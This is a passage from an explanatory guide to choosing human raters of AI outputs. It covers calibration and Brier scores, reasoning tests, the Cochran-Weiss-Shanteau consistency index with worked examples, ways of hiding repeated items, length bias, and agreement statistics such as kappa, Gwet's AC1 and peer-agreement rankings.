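| Candidate | Stated confidence | Choices | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
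| A | 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| B | 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| C | 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Candidates A and B both answer 30 of 40 questions correctly, or 75%. A's average confidence is also 75%, but B's is 91%, so B is overconfident by 16 percentage points. B would probably make the better impression in an interview, but A is more useful because when A reports 60% confidence, the developer knows to get another opinion.

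The calibration score is the squared gap between confidence and share correct at each confidence level, averaged over all the choices. It is 0 for A and 0.027 for B, but it is also 0 for C, who guesses every time and says so, so calibration alone can't identify a good judge. The Brier score also rewards being surer when right than when wrong, and it separates all three, with 0.33 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.50 for C. In the Good Judgment Project, most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, and the best ones stood out mainly by how much surer they were when right than when wrong.

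Without correct answers, the last two columns of the table would be empty, and a few answers aren't enough to fill them reliably. If someone is right 80% of the time in the long run when they say 80%, their share correct over ten such choices will still typically differ from 80% by about 13 points through luck. B's 60% on ten choices is therefore weak evidence that B is overconfident at that level. B's overall overconfidence is better supported because it is based on all 40 choices.

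Known answers are easier to get with a quiz on established facts, and Roger Cooke's method similarly weights experts by their performance on test questions. But calibration on facts may not carry over to the real task. In the studies reviewed by Atanasov and Himmelstein, overconfidence on a political quiz had a correlation of only about 0.15 with forecasting error. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) found that a test of general-knowledge calibration gave little information about forecasters at any skill level, and suggested dropping it.

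### Reasoning tests and ways of working

Short reasoning tests predict accuracy better than anything on a CV. They include number series, visual patterns, and word problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Scores on a single test usually correlate with accuracy at between 0.15 and 0.30. In the Good Judgment data, two freely available tests together predicted accuracy as well as a set that included commercial ones. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

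Longer test batteries built for the purpose seem to do much better. In the adaptive-testing study, the average score on a full set of cognitive tests correlated at −0.7 with forecasting error, and the score on a shorter selection at −0.61. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. These results would justify an hour of most candidates' time if the job were forecasting. They are only a promising lead for judging proofs or research plans, because the researchers validated the tests against forecasts of events.

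Questionnaires about thinking style are much weaker predictors. Tetlock found that "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. The result became famous, but among the Good Judgment forecasters the fox-hedgehog scale had no significant relation to accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that such scales lose value once people know which answers look good, and job applicants have a strong incentive to give those answers.

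How people work is more informative than how they describe themselves. Good forecasters revised their forecasts often and in small steps. Explanations that compared the event with similar past cases correlated with smaller errors (−0.18 and −0.32 in two studies), while those that focused on the future correlated with larger ones. A developer could ask candidates to assess a research plan in writing, then give them new information and see how much they revise their assessment. The developer would have to watch them work, because a chatbot can supply the comparisons with past cases.

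Logical coherence is another sign of competence that a developer can check without an answer key. A candidate who gives a plan a 70% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure has made a mistake, whether or not the plan succeeds. In a study of 75 forecasters, scores on an 18-item coherence test had a correlation of −0.50 with error, and scores on a nine-item version had a correlation of −0.39. A developer could also include questions that have no correct answer and see who skips them, but the evidence for this is less clear. In one study, skipping them had a correlation of −0.46 with error, but the adaptive-testing study lists its impossible-question test among the uninformative ones.

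The most practical cue may be a single sample of the work. One of the 15 incentives in the key-pressing study paid four cents per 100 points, and forecasters could estimate its effect well from the results they had already seen for zero, one and ten cents. Those who did well on this item also did better on the others. Each extra 100 points of error on it went with about 31 extra points of error on the other items among online workers, 24 among students and 9 among academics. Using this item together with measures of effort and confidence, DellaVigna and Pope selected a fifth of the students, and this group was more accurate than the academics. The same procedure didn't find a more accurate group among the academics themselves, so this kind of screening may be more useful for a varied pool of applicants than for a panel of established experts.

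### Whom to invite

The developer should require enough subject knowledge to understand the material, but give no extra credit for credentials beyond that minimum. A degree, a relevant job or a short knowledge test can each show that a candidate meets it. Publications on the exact topic are a reasonable ground for an invitation, given the mixed evidence. Good results on reasoning tests, a coherence test or a work sample are better grounds, and should be enough to invite someone without the usual career. Seniority, citation counts, fame and self-rated expertise don't justify considering a candidate ahead of others.

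The shortlist should also be long. Suppose a developer has 100 applicants and reasoning scores that correlate 0.27 with accuracy. If it invites the top 20 scorers, it can expect to include about six of the 20 best judges, compared with four if it chose applicants at random. If it invites the top 50, it can expect to include about 13 of them. A correlation this weak can't justify hiring anyone, and a strict cutoff would exclude most of the best judges.

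A few places are worth giving to applicants drawn at random from those who meet the minimum. If only high scorers take the later tests, the developer will have no low scorers to compare them with, and the narrow range of reasoning scores will make those scores look less useful than they are.

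## Testing a rater against themselves: discrimination and consistency

The hidden repeats from the pilot can also test each shortlisted candidate. The test has to measure discrimination and consistency together, because either is easy to achieve alone. Someone who gives every output a 5 is perfectly consistent, and someone who picks numbers at random gives different outputs different scores.

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined discrimination and consistency in a ratio, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index. The index is also named after the statistician William Cochran, who, according to *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009), had earlier proposed using the same kind of ratio to compare response instruments.

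### Calculating the index

Suppose a rater scores n items r times each. M is the rater's average score for an item, and GM is the grand mean, the average of all the rater's scores.

Discrimination = r × (sum over items of (M − GM)²) / (n − 1)

Inconsistency = (sum over all scores of (score − M)²) / (n(r − 1))

CWS index = discrimination / inconsistency

Statisticians call the first quantity the mean square between items and the second the mean square within items. To see why the ratio is useful, think of each score as the rater's stable opinion of the item plus a random slip. Inconsistency estimates the variance of the slips. Discrimination estimates the variance of the slips plus r times the variance of the opinions, because an item's average still contains some of the slips. The ratio therefore estimates

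1 + r × (variance of opinions) / (variance of slips).

A rater who guesses has no stable opinions and should get an index of about 1. The index rises as the differences between the rater's opinions grow relative to the slips.

In the following example, three raters score four outputs twice each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rater | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS index |
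|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 8 | 9, 9 | 16.33 | 0.25 | 65.3 |
| B | 8, 3 | 9, 6 | 4, 9 | 7, 8 | 1.83 | 7.5 | 0.24 |
| C | 9, 9 | 7, 8 | 5, 5 | 2, 3 | 16.33 | 0.25 | 65.3 |

A's averages for the four outputs are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 9, and the grand mean is 6. The squared distances from the grand mean add up to 24.5. Doubling that, because there are two scores per output, and dividing by 3 gives a discrimination of 16.33. A's two scores for output 1 each lie 0.5 from their average, which contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to inconsistency. Output 3 also contributes 0.5, and outputs 2 and 4 contribute nothing. Dividing the total of 1 by 4 gives an inconsistency of 0.25.

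B changes the score for output 1 from 8 to 3 and the score for output 3 from 4 to 9. These changes are much larger than the differences between B's averages, so the index is below 1.

C scores by length, and the longest outputs happen to be the ones A thinks worst. C gives A's pairs of scores in reverse order, so the two have the same index. If A's scores are accurate, C's correlate with the truth at about −0.98.

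### The limit that consistency sets on accuracy

The index is a rescaled version of the intraclass correlation. Applied to one rater's repeated scores, this correlation is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from stable opinions. It equals

(CWS − 1) / (CWS + r − 1),

or (CWS − 1)/(CWS + 1) when the rater scores everything twice. A and C get 0.97. B gets −0.61, which in practice means zero.

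This correlation is the reliability of a single score by that rater, and it limits the rater's validity. Slips are random, so they have no relation to the truth. They add variance to the scores without adding information, which weakens the scores' correlation with the truth by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability:

validity = (correlation of stable opinions with the truth) × √reliability

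The first factor can't exceed 1, which explains the square-root limit on validity mentioned earlier.

| CWS index (two scores per item) | Reliability | Highest possible validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 65.3 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Someone with an index of 2 can't have a validity of 0.8 on those items, whatever their credentials, but someone with an index of 65 could have any validity up to 0.98, including C's strongly negative one. Weiss and Shanteau therefore describe a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

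Four outputs are too few for a precise result. If opinions and slips both follow a bell curve, a rater who guesses has a 5% chance of getting an index above 6.6 on a test this short. The 95% interval for A's index runs from about 6.5 to 990. B's runs from 0.02 to 3.7. The upper end of B's interval corresponds to a reliability of 0.57, so B might be a mediocre rater who scored badly by chance.

With 30 outputs scored twice, a guesser has a 5% chance of getting an index above about 1.85. An observed index of 5 has an interval from 2.4 to 10.5, which corresponds to a reliability between 0.41 and 0.83. This many outputs is enough to separate guessers from competent raters but not to rank the competent ones, because two raters' indexes would have to differ by nearly a factor of three before luck became an unlikely explanation.

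### Choosing the items

The index depends on the items as much as on the rater. *Expertise-based ranking of experts* (Herowati, Ciptomulyono and colleagues, 2017) works through the scores of a physician who estimated how likely patients were to have chronic heart failure. The physician unknowingly saw five of the cases twice and gave them 96 and 96, 18 and 12, 94 and 91, 95 and 98, and 25 and 27, which yields an index of 580.

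Most of that comes from the contrast between patients who almost certainly had heart failure and patients who probably did not. The same physician's index is 3.2 when calculated from only the three patients who scored above 90. The physician was just as careful with those three patients, but they were much more alike.

A developer therefore can't compare two raters who scored different items. If one rater gets a mixture of excellent and hopeless research plans and the other gets only competent ones, the first will look far more skilled. The simplest fix is to give every rater the same repeated items. If that isn't possible, the developer can sort items into bands of similar difficulty and variety and give each rater the same number from each band, but the comparison will only be as good as the sorting.

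The test items should also resemble the raters' actual work. If raters will mostly compare plans from two versions of the same model, the plans will be close in quality, and a test full of obvious contrasts will make nearly everyone look capable. But if the test contains only near-identical plans, even good raters will get an index close to 1.

For a given number of scores, it is usually better to repeat many items once than a few items many times. Sixty scores could cover 30 items twice or ten items six times. The second plan measures slips more precisely, but its estimate of discrimination depends heavily on which ten items the developer chose.

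### Hiding the repeats

A rater who remembers giving an output a 7 can give it a 7 again without judging it. The second score then contains no new error, so the index is too high. Herowati and colleagues regard this as a serious practical weakness, because it is hard to get a second judgment that is not influenced by the first.

The usual defence is to hide the repeats among other items. The physicians in the heart failure example rated 45 patients, only five of whom appeared again. In *Identification of occupational therapy clinical expertise*, Rassafiani, Ziviani and colleagues (2009) gave therapists 110 cases, 20 of which were repeats. The other items can be real work that the developer wants done anyway.

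A longer gap between the two ratings also helps. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), student graders scored the same set of answers again after ten weeks, using the same rubric. In between, they had graded many other tasks with different rubrics, so they probably remembered little of their first scoring. But they had also gained ten weeks of experience, so a changed score might have been an improvement, which would still count as inconsistency.

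A uniform change in strictness is easy to separate out. If a rater has become a point stricter about everything, every score in the second session will be a point lower, and the formula will count the drop as inconsistency. The developer can remove this effect by subtracting each session's average from that session's scores before calculating the index, which leaves only the changes that differ between items.

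Rewording the copies makes them harder to recognise. For a research plan, the developer might change the project's name, reorder the sections and paraphrase the introduction, but leave the method and budget alone. The rewording might make the plan clearer or introduce a mistake, and then a careful rater should change the score. To check for this, the developer can use exact copies for half of the repeats. If raters are much less consistent on the reworded half, either they remembered the exact copies or the rewording changed more than the developer intended, and someone should reread those plans.

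Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, object that methods based on discrimination and consistency are slow because people have to answer the same or very similar questions repeatedly. They are right about this. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes for a comparison of research plans, so 30 repeats would add more than 22 hours of work per candidate. Lee and colleagues also object that such methods require the answers to the discrimination questions, but this is wrong for the CWS index, since its formula contains only the rater's own scores.

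### A version for choices between two outputs

Many raters choose the better of two outputs and never give a score. The developer can still calculate the index by labelling the outputs in each pair X and Y at random and recording a choice of X as 1 and a choice of Y as 0. If a rater makes the same choice on both showings for a share a of the pairs, inconsistency is (1 − a)/2 and discrimination is close to a/2. The index is therefore about

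a / (1 − a),

the number of repeated choices divided by the number of reversed ones. A rater who repeats 16 choices out of 20 gets 4, and a guesser should get about 1. If the developer swaps the order of the outputs on the second showing, a rater who always picks the first one gets 0.

There is a limit on accuracy here too. If the two showings are independent, the rater's average chance of choosing correctly can't be higher than

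(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

A rater who repeats 80% of choices can be at most 89% accurate, even if some pairs are much harder than others. With only 20 pairs, this estimate is again rough. If a rater repeats 16 of the 20 choices, the 95% interval for the long-run repeat rate runs from 56% to 94%, so the limit on accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 97%.

Herowati and colleagues propose a version that needs no repeats. The rater states the strength of each preference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. In their invented example, five art experts compare four paintings. One expert prefers painting 1 to painting 3 with a strength of 0.8 and painting 3 to painting 2 with a strength of 0.4. Under the method's rule, the strength of preference for painting 1 over painting 2 should be 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, but the expert gave 0.4. A similar calculation through painting 4 gives 0.85.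 The method treats the stated value and the two implied ones as three repeats of the same judgment and calculates the index from them. The experts get indexes between 2.4 and 52.

This avoids the problem of memory, but the rater has to compare every item with every other. Seven plans require 21 comparisons, and Herowati and colleagues suggest stopping at about that number. The rule is also questionable. Under it, two preferences of 0.9 imply a third of 1.3, which the scale doesn't allow, so a rater with strong and sensible preferences can look inconsistent. The method also measures only whether a rater's answers fit together on one occasion, so someone whose answers would be entirely different next week can still do well.

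### How the index compares with real accuracy

Researchers can validate the CWS index on a task that has correct answers by calculating the index without using those answers, then checking whether it identifies the accurate people. *Criteria for performance evaluation* describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 20 students added or multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each problem stayed on the screen for three or five seconds, and students had 30 seconds to answer, so they mostly had to estimate. For each operation, they answered 64 problems twice at each of three difficulty levels. The students' ranking by average error size had a correlation of 0.46 with their ranking by CWS index.

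In the second experiment, 12 experienced golfers each made 42 putts at a target between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball travelled, without using the position of the target. The golfers' rankings on the index and on accuracy had a correlation of 0.68.

Under the bell-curve approximation used earlier for forecasters, these correlations mean that picking the person with the higher index would identify the more accurate of two students about 66% of the time and the more accurate of two golfers about 74% of the time. Short reasoning tests identified the better of two forecasters 59% of the time. However, the samples were small, and the 95% intervals for the correlations run from about 0.02 to 0.75 for the students and from 0.17 to 0.90 for the golfers.

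Ranking the golfers by how close their putts came to the group's average distance was simpler and did better, correlating at 0.89 with accuracy. This works when the group is right on average, as golfers putting at a visible target tend to be.

Both tasks also favoured the CWS index. A student asked to add two numbers has little reason to consistently do something else, and a golfer can see the target. A reviewer of research plans can easily score something other than the plan's merit, so the index would probably be worse at identifying accurate reviewers.

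The index has also done well in simulations of air traffic control. In realistic simulations, professional controllers with higher indexes made fewer separation errors, in which planes get too close together. In a simpler simulation, the index fell as researchers added more planes. It also kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling.

*Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members* (Weiss, 2007) reports a similar advantage for teams of simulated controllers, in a project for the US Air Force. Experts make too few errors for an error count to distinguish them, but the index can use things that happen on every trial. Serious mistakes may be rare among raters too, so the index could also help with them. Weaker teams improved with practice but did not catch up with the teams that were best at the start, which suggests that an early test can help predict later performance.

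The controllers' index used the time that planes took to cross the sector. Researchers chose that measure only after some experience with the task, and if they chose it partly because it gave sensible results, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A developer also has to choose which judgment to base the index on. Raters might be consistent about a plan's clarity but not about its chance of success, so the index is worth calculating only for the judgment the developer needs.

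### Studies that used experience as the yardstick

In professions where judgments can't be checked against correct answers, researchers have mostly compared the index with training or experience. In one comparison, 58 professionals from four fields read descriptions of workplaces and judged how likely staff were to complain of disorders of the hand, arm or shoulder. Ergonomists had the highest average index. They scored significantly higher than 148 students on an introductory course and every other profession except occupational health advisers. The index rose with the level of training but not with years of experience.

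Rassafiani and colleagues tested 18 occupational therapists who had all worked with children with cerebral palsy for more than five years. One group of therapists discriminated well and judged consistently, and the other did neither. The groups had similar experience and worked in similar settings, but they chose different treatments and made decisions in different ways. The index evidently reflected a real difference in how these therapists worked, although this doesn't show that the first group's patients fared better. Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006), in *People who judge people*, also applied the index to occupational therapists, who had to decide which clients should get therapy first.

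Testing the index by comparing experienced and inexperienced people is partly circular. Higher indexes among experienced people support the index only if experience brings skill, and in many fields it brings little. If experienced people don't get higher indexes, the index may be a poor measure of skill, or their experience may not have made them more skilled.

The least favourable result comes from aviation. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flights in various weather conditions. The three groups' indexes did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the index. Geography students are unlikely to judge flying risks as well as pilots do, so the index probably failed here.

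The two parts of the index help explain why. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, as one would hope, but the geography students were the most consistent. Pauley and colleagues suspected that people were remembering their earlier answers, so they ran a second study with a blocking task meant to reduce reliance on memory. This time the index rose with flight experience.

That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The second study included only qualified pilots, so it didn't test whether the new procedure would have separated them from the students. Still, a developer should look at discrimination and inconsistency separately as well as at their ratio. If a candidate gives one output a 7 and all the others a 6, then repeats those scores exactly, the inconsistency is zero and the ratio is infinite, but the candidate may only be remembering a simple pattern.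 A finer scale makes exact repetition less likely, and requiring a minimum level of discrimination would exclude such a candidate anyway.

### Consistent use of the wrong feature

Rater C shows the most serious problem with the index. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour, although the predictions have no connection with what happens. Similarly, raters may well respond to length, confident wording, technical vocabulary or neat formatting. These features are easy to see and don't change between showings, so a rater who relies on them will often be more consistent than one who tries to judge the substance.

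The developer can expose a rater like C by changing the suspect feature in the second copy of each output. Suppose the developer shortens the long outputs and pads the short ones, reversing their order by length without changing their substance. A, who judges the substance, gives the same scores as before. C now gives output 1 a 9 and then a 3, output 2 a 7 and then a 5, output 3 a 5 and then an 8, and output 4 a 2 and then a 9. C's discrimination falls to 0.33, inconsistency rises to 12.25, and the index drops from 65.3 to 0.03.

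This is probably the most useful adaptation of the test for AI work, because language models can easily produce padded or reformatted copies. A person with subject knowledge should confirm that each copy keeps the substance of the original. The change must also be one that a good rater would ignore. For example, padding can make a plan worse by adding steps that cost money, and a rater would be right to mark it down for that reason.

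The developer also has to suspect the feature in advance, because the test won't reveal that raters rely on something nobody has thought of. Correlating each rater's scores with easily measured properties, such as word count or the number of citations, can suggest candidates. A high correlation shows which feature to change next time, but it doesn't prove a bad habit, since better plans may be longer.

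### Constant bias

Adding 2 to all of A's scores would leave A's index at 65.3. Halving them would too, because discrimination and inconsistency would both fall to a quarter. The index therefore can't show whether a rater is too generous or uses only part of the scale.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer uses them only to decide which of two plans is better, a generous rater does no harm, as long as the same person scores both. But if a score above some threshold triggers extra safeguards, a rater who always scores a point too low could lead the developer to treat a dangerous model as safe.

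Researchers in education estimate this kind of bias separately. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) uses a statistical model that gives each essay marker one value for discrimination and another for severity. It also finds that the markers' capability varied with the subject, and that on average they were better at marking essays about family than about sport. A similar model could help a developer adjust for generous and strict raters. Without correct answers, though, it can only estimate how severe raters are compared with each other, so the developer couldn't tell from the scores if all of them were too generous.

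### Raters who know about the test

Participants in the arithmetic and putting experiments knew nothing about the index and were trying to be accurate. A paid rater who learns that consistency affects their contract has a reason to aim for consistency itself. They could keep notes of earlier scores, search for a phrase they recognise, adopt a rule such as one point per hundred words, or paste every output into the same chatbot and copy its score.

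Some of these tactics are easy to block. The developer can stop raters from seeing their earlier answers, reword the repeats so that raters can't find them by searching for a phrase, and spread them across different weeks. Changing the length or format of the repeats defeats simple scoring rules based on those features. A rater's use of a chatbot is harder to detect, because a chatbot's scores may survive rewording and reformatting better than a person's. Asking raters to explain a few scores briefly out loud would catch some people who haven't read the material.

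The developer should tell raters that it checks quality, but it need not say which items are repeats or give the formula. Paying bonuses for a high index would be unwise, because raters who want the bonus would become reluctant to change their minds, even when they find a real flaw on a second reading.

### Use with AI raters

No AI laboratory or research group seems to have published results from applying the CWS index to its raters, though some may have calculated the same ratio under another name. The main evidence for the index therefore comes from arithmetic, sport, health care and aviation, and nobody has shown how well it would identify good judges of AI outputs.

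Some AI researchers do check raters against themselves by other means. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) had evaluators compare texts written to counter particular claims. Each claim had 130 texts, which made 8,385 possible pairs. Each evaluator judged 170 pairs that no other evaluator judged, so the researchers couldn't directly measure agreement between evaluators.

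They instead ranked the texts by each evaluator's own choices, using wins minus losses, and measured how well each ranking matched the choices it came from. Some match was inevitable, because each text appeared in fewer than three of an evaluator's comparisons on average and every win raised the winner's place. So they shuffled each evaluator's choices 1,000 times to see how much consistency chance would produce. The real choices were significantly more consistent than the shuffled ones.

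This check uses only comparisons that the developer needs anyway. It tests whether an evaluator's choices are consistent with each other, but like the method of Herowati and colleagues, it doesn't test whether the evaluator would make the same choices again. An evaluator who always preferred the longer text would do very well. Adding 20 or 30 hidden repeats, some with the length changed, would have tested both whether evaluators repeat their choices and whether they favor longer texts.

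For a developer choosing raters now, the index is most useful for excluding candidates. If most candidates get an index above 5 on the same 30 items and one gets 1.2, the developer can reject that person with reasonable confidence, or at least retest them. Among those who pass, small differences in the index are mostly due to luck and shouldn't decide who gets the job. A and C would both pass an ordinary test with exact copies, even though they rank the four outputs in opposite orders and can't both be right.

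## Comparing raters with each other: agreement and its failures

A developer that can't choose between A and C could ask eight more raters to score the same four outputs. If most of them rank the outputs as A does, C will look like the outlier. But if most of them score by length, as C does, C will look like one of the best raters and A like one of the worst. Comparing raters with their peers can expose one person's bad habit, but it rewards a bad habit that most of the panel shares.

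The comparison is cheap, because developers often have several people rate the same outputs anyway and nobody has to judge anything twice.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It makes no allowance for luck, and two people flipping coins will agree on half of all two-option items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

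P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the shares of outputs that the two raters put in each category, then adding up the products, gives E. If both raters call half of the outputs faulty, E is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of ratings drawn at random from everyone's pooled ratings. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 10 as worse than one between 6 and 7.

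Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates E differently. With two categories, E is 2s(1 − s), where s is the average share of outputs that the raters put in one category. For Q categories, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives E as the sum of s(1 − s) over the categories, divided by Q − 1.

These statistics can give very different results for the same level of agreement. The table shows two cases in which two raters check 100 outputs for faults and agree on 90. Faults are common in the first case and rare in the second.

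| | Faults common | Faults rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say fine | 45 | 90 |
| Both say faulty | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first rater says faulty | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says faulty | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

If faults are rare and two raters each answer "fine" 95% of the time, the chance agreement used in kappa (E) is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Raters who agree on 90% of items then get a kappa slightly below zero. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the paradox becomes noticeable once one answer applies to more than about 60% of items, while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement.

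Some researchers treat the paradox as a defect and prefer AC1, but kappa is more informative in this example. Each rater flagged five outputs, none of them the same, so the counts give no evidence that either rater can find faults.

A low kappa doesn't prove that raters are bad. Suppose two raters each classify 95% of faulty outputs and 95% of fine outputs correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of outputs however many are faulty, but their kappa falls from 0.81 when half the outputs are faulty to 0.45 when 5% are and 0.14 when 1% are. Their AC1 stays between 0.81 and 0.89. But two raters who flag 5% of outputs at random get an AC1 of 0.90, so a developer using AC1 could not tell them from the skilled pair.

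Kappa can also be misleadingly high. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 outputs and each flags half of them, kappa is 0.20. If they still agree on 60, but one flags 70 outputs and the other flags only 30 of those 70, kappa rises to 0.31, even though one rater is much stricter than the other. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* describes this as a second paradox.

Looking at the counts themselves is therefore safest. In the example with common faults, the second rater also flagged 45 of the 50 outputs that the first rater flagged. In the example with rare faults, the second rater flagged none of the first rater's 5. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly advises calculating kappa separately for each category. A developer that wants to know who can find rare faults should also draw much of the test from outputs that somebody has already questioned, and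 give every rater the same outputs.

Verbal labels for these statistics add to the confusion. On a widely used scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder got a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses would show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the kappa labels to AC1 for this reason.

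### Why accurate raters tend to agree

Agreement statistics describe a pair or panel of raters. To choose individuals, a developer needs to know whether the raters who agree most with their peers are also the most accurate. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) show in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that they often are for two-option judgments.

By the earlier formula for two raters who make mistakes independently, a rater who is right with probability a and a peer who is right with probability p agree with probability

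ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

For another rater, who is right with probability b, the corresponding figure is bp + (1 − b)(1 − p). The difference between the two raters' agreement with the peer is

(a − b)(2p − 1).

A more accurate rater agrees with a peer more often if the peer is right more than half the time. For example, if the peer is 70% accurate, a 90% accurate rater agrees with them 66% of the time and a 60% accurate rater agrees 54% of the time. The order reverses if the peer is right less than half the time, so with a 40% accurate peer, the better rater agrees 42% of the time and the worse one 48%.

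A developer can't be sure that any one peer is right more than half the time, so Kurvers and colleagues average each rater's agreement with everyone else. In a panel of N people, the expected difference between two raters becomes

(a − b) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p* − 1),

where p* is the average accuracy of the other N − 2 people. The fraction appears because each of the two raters is also the other's peer, and their agreement with each other raises both averages equally. So some of the panel can be worse than chance, as long as the others' average is above 0.5.

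The method quickly separates good raters from poor ones, but it is slow to separate good raters from slightly better ones. Consider the case of a ten-member panel in which raters make mistakes independently and everyone but the two being compared is right 70% of the time. After 25 items, a rater with 90% accuracy will rank above one with 60% accuracy about 97% of the time. A rater with 75% accuracy will rank above one with 70% accuracy only about 62% of the time.

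Kurvers and colleagues tested the prediction on four sets of judgments whose correct answers were known. They calculated each person's average agreement with the others and compared it with that person's accuracy.

| Task | People | Items | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer on mammograms | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Finding melanoma in images of skin | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
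| Forecasting world events | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Judging which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are much higher than those for degrees, reputation or reasoning tests. They also held up when the researchers chose people by their agreement on some items and measured their accuracy on others. Between 20 and 30 judgments were enough to choose well. Accurate people tended to agree with each other, while inaccurate people made different mistakes and so did not consistently agree with anyone.

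The weaker result for mammograms may be partly because few of the women had cancer (27 of 155). A radiologist who called every mammogram healthy would often agree with colleagues but would miss every cancer. Such a radiologist would score no better than chance on accuracy, because the study gave cancers and healthy cases equal weight when measuring accuracy on the two medical tasks.

### When most of the panel is wrong

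In all four datasets, people were right well over half the time on average. Kurvers and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume this for most two-option problems. The assumption is harder to defend for research proposals, where the *TASTE* researchers' initial agreement of 53% is compatible with an average accuracy of either 62% or 38%. Even if peers were 62% accurate, a rater with 90% accuracy would agree with them only 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a rater with 60% accuracy.

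An average above 0.5 also guarantees nothing about particular items. Kurvers and colleagues separated the cases that most people got right from those that most people got wrong, and found that agreement correlated with accuracy only in the first group. The method therefore finds people who are good at ordinary cases. Developers often hire specialists for deceptive cases, where a good judge has to disagree with the majority, as with Koriat's misleading lines. Asking raters to predict each other's answers may help with such cases.

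The derivation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Kurvers and colleagues simulated panels of ten whose members copied an opinion leader's mistakes to varying degrees. Copying weakened the correlation between agreement and accuracy, but eliminated it only when copying was at its maximum and there were few items. The simulations spread copying evenly over the panel, and Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when some groups share mistakes more than others.

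Ranking reviewers by how often they agree with the rest of the panel can put the least accurate ones on top. In a hypothetical panel of ten, six reviewers always choose the longer research plan, which is the better one in 60% of pairs. The other four judge the substance and are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A reviewer who goes by length agrees with the other five on every pair and with the four careful reviewers on 56% of pairs, for an average of 80%. A careful reviewer agrees with the rest of the panel only 60% of the time on average. All six reviewers who go by length therefore rank above the four careful ones, even though the panel's average accuracy is 68%.

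The developer can look for shared biases by checking which raters agree with each other. Near-perfect agreement within a group on a hard task is suspicious. Having the group rate padded and shortened copies of the same answers would show whether length explains the agreement. People who have used the same chatbot, taken the same training or sat next to each other may also form such a group. More elaborate statistical models, which estimate each rater's error rates from the pattern of answers, can allow for some of these shared influences.

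### Scoring forecasts against the panel

Raters who give probabilities provide more information than those who only choose. One reviewer might give a research plan an 80% chance of success and another 55%, and percent agreement would treat both as predicting success. With a known outcome, the developer could calculate Brier scores. Without one, it can use a proxy score, which replaces the outcome with the average forecast of the other raters:

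proxy score = 2 × (rater's forecast − others' average)²

If the others' forecasts average 70%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.02 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.32. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score.

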